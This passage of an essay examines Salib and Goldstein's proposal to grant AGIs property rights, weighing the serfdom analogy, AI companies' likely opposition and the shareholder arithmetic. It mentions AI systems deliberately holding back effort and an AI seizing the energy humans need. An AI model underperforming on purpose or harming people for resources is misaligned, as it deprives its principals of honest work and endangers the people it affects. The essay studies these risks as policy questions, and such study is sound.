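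Their second argument is about prosperity. In their Windfall Trust article, they cite a study by Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya finding that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's industrial output by between 39% and 86% and its GDP by nearly 18%. They expect an economy of unfree AGIs to have similar problems: workers who hold back effort, little innovation, talent stuck in the wrong jobs and nobody properly accountable for harm.

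Serfs held back effort because their lords could take more from them when they produced more. Whether an AI system would do the same depends on whether it has goals of its own that money would help it achieve. Salib and Goldstein argue that AGIs will have such goals, and today's systems already show some signs of them. But we can't use the Russian figures to estimate how large the effect would be in software that its makers can retrain.

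### Would AI companies be the main opponents?

According to the same article, unfree labour can last so long despite these costs because it makes a small group rich, and that group then defends it, much as Olson would have predicted. American slaveholders also opposed technologies that would have reduced the demand for slaves.

If Salib and Goldstein are right, the main opponents of AI entitlement will be AI companies and other owners of AI systems. The self-repeal argument expects these same owners to be among those demanding AI economic rights. Salib and Goldstein write that AI companies want "100% of the value that their AIs can produce", or as much of it as possible. They doubt that a company would give an obsolete system its own bank account unless the law required it. Salib accepted on AXRP that the proposal was radical from the companies' point of view.

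Salib and Goldstein think their proposal is politically easier than rights based on AI welfare because it offers humans safety in return. I doubt this would win over the owners of AI systems. Suppose that letting AI systems keep a fifth of their earnings costs one company $200 million a year and reduces the expected damage from conflict by $100 billion a year worldwide. If the company's shareholders own 0.1% of what is at risk, their share of the benefit is only $100 million, so they lose $100 million a year overall.

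There is little direct evidence yet that companies would fight, but no legislature is close to taking anything from them. A bill that forced companies to share their systems' earnings would be a better test than Ohio's.

One reply is that companies could keep a share, such as the capped percentage of revenue that Salib suggested, though owners of existing agents would still lose heavily. Salib expects that without such a payment, companies would either stop building AI systems that qualify for rights or move to another country. AXRP's host, Filan, noted that the percentage would act as a tax on every deal the AI made, and so discourage some of the trade that is supposed to keep the peace. A cap would eventually end the tax.

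Owners might also support AI rights because growth would eventually make them richer. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, AI systems consume half of all resources. Humans would still be better off once the economy was more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. If rights raised annual growth from 3% to 5%, this would take about 36 years. An investor who discounts at 10% a year values a dollar received in 36 years at about three cents today. AI rights could therefore be very bad for current shareholders even if they greatly benefited humanity.

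Salib and Goldstein reject the view that companies will matter little because rights so valuable to both sides will emerge anyway. They argue that judges are unlikely to ignore written law to enforce an AI's contract, and that legal change is slow, so the rights may not arrive in time unless people start work on them early.

The public could be as large an obstacle as the companies. *Consider granting AIs freedom* is sympathetic to the idea but concedes that it would probably be very unpopular. One reader of a post about *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether capable AGIs with property rights would soon own everything.

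The answer depends on whether humans would still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein point out that a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour should pay an accountant $300 to do her taxes, even if she could do them herself in half an hour, because that half hour is worth $500 to her. An AI short of computer chips might hire humans for the same reason, since humans don't need chips to live. If it were short of energy, it would gain more by taking the energy that keeps humans alive. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trade would then no longer protect humans. To address inequality, they propose taxing large fortunes, regardless of who or what owns them.

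Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, also argues that AGI will concentrate power in those who control its infrastructure, but he proposes a different solution. He calls for a new social contract so that humans who can no longer earn a living from their labour keep their place in the economy. Voters would probably support sharing the owners' profits more readily than giving AI systems bank accounts.

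If AI systems won a right to property, somebody would have to defend it. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on giving AI systems political rights, and suggest that the law could forbid these systems to buy political influence. They note that foreign companies and immigrants often keep their property without a vote, because governments benefit from trading with them. But foreign companies have human shareholders, and immigrants have relatives, employers and home governments that can speak up for them. An AI that kept all its earnings might have no human beneficiary with a reason to speak up for it.
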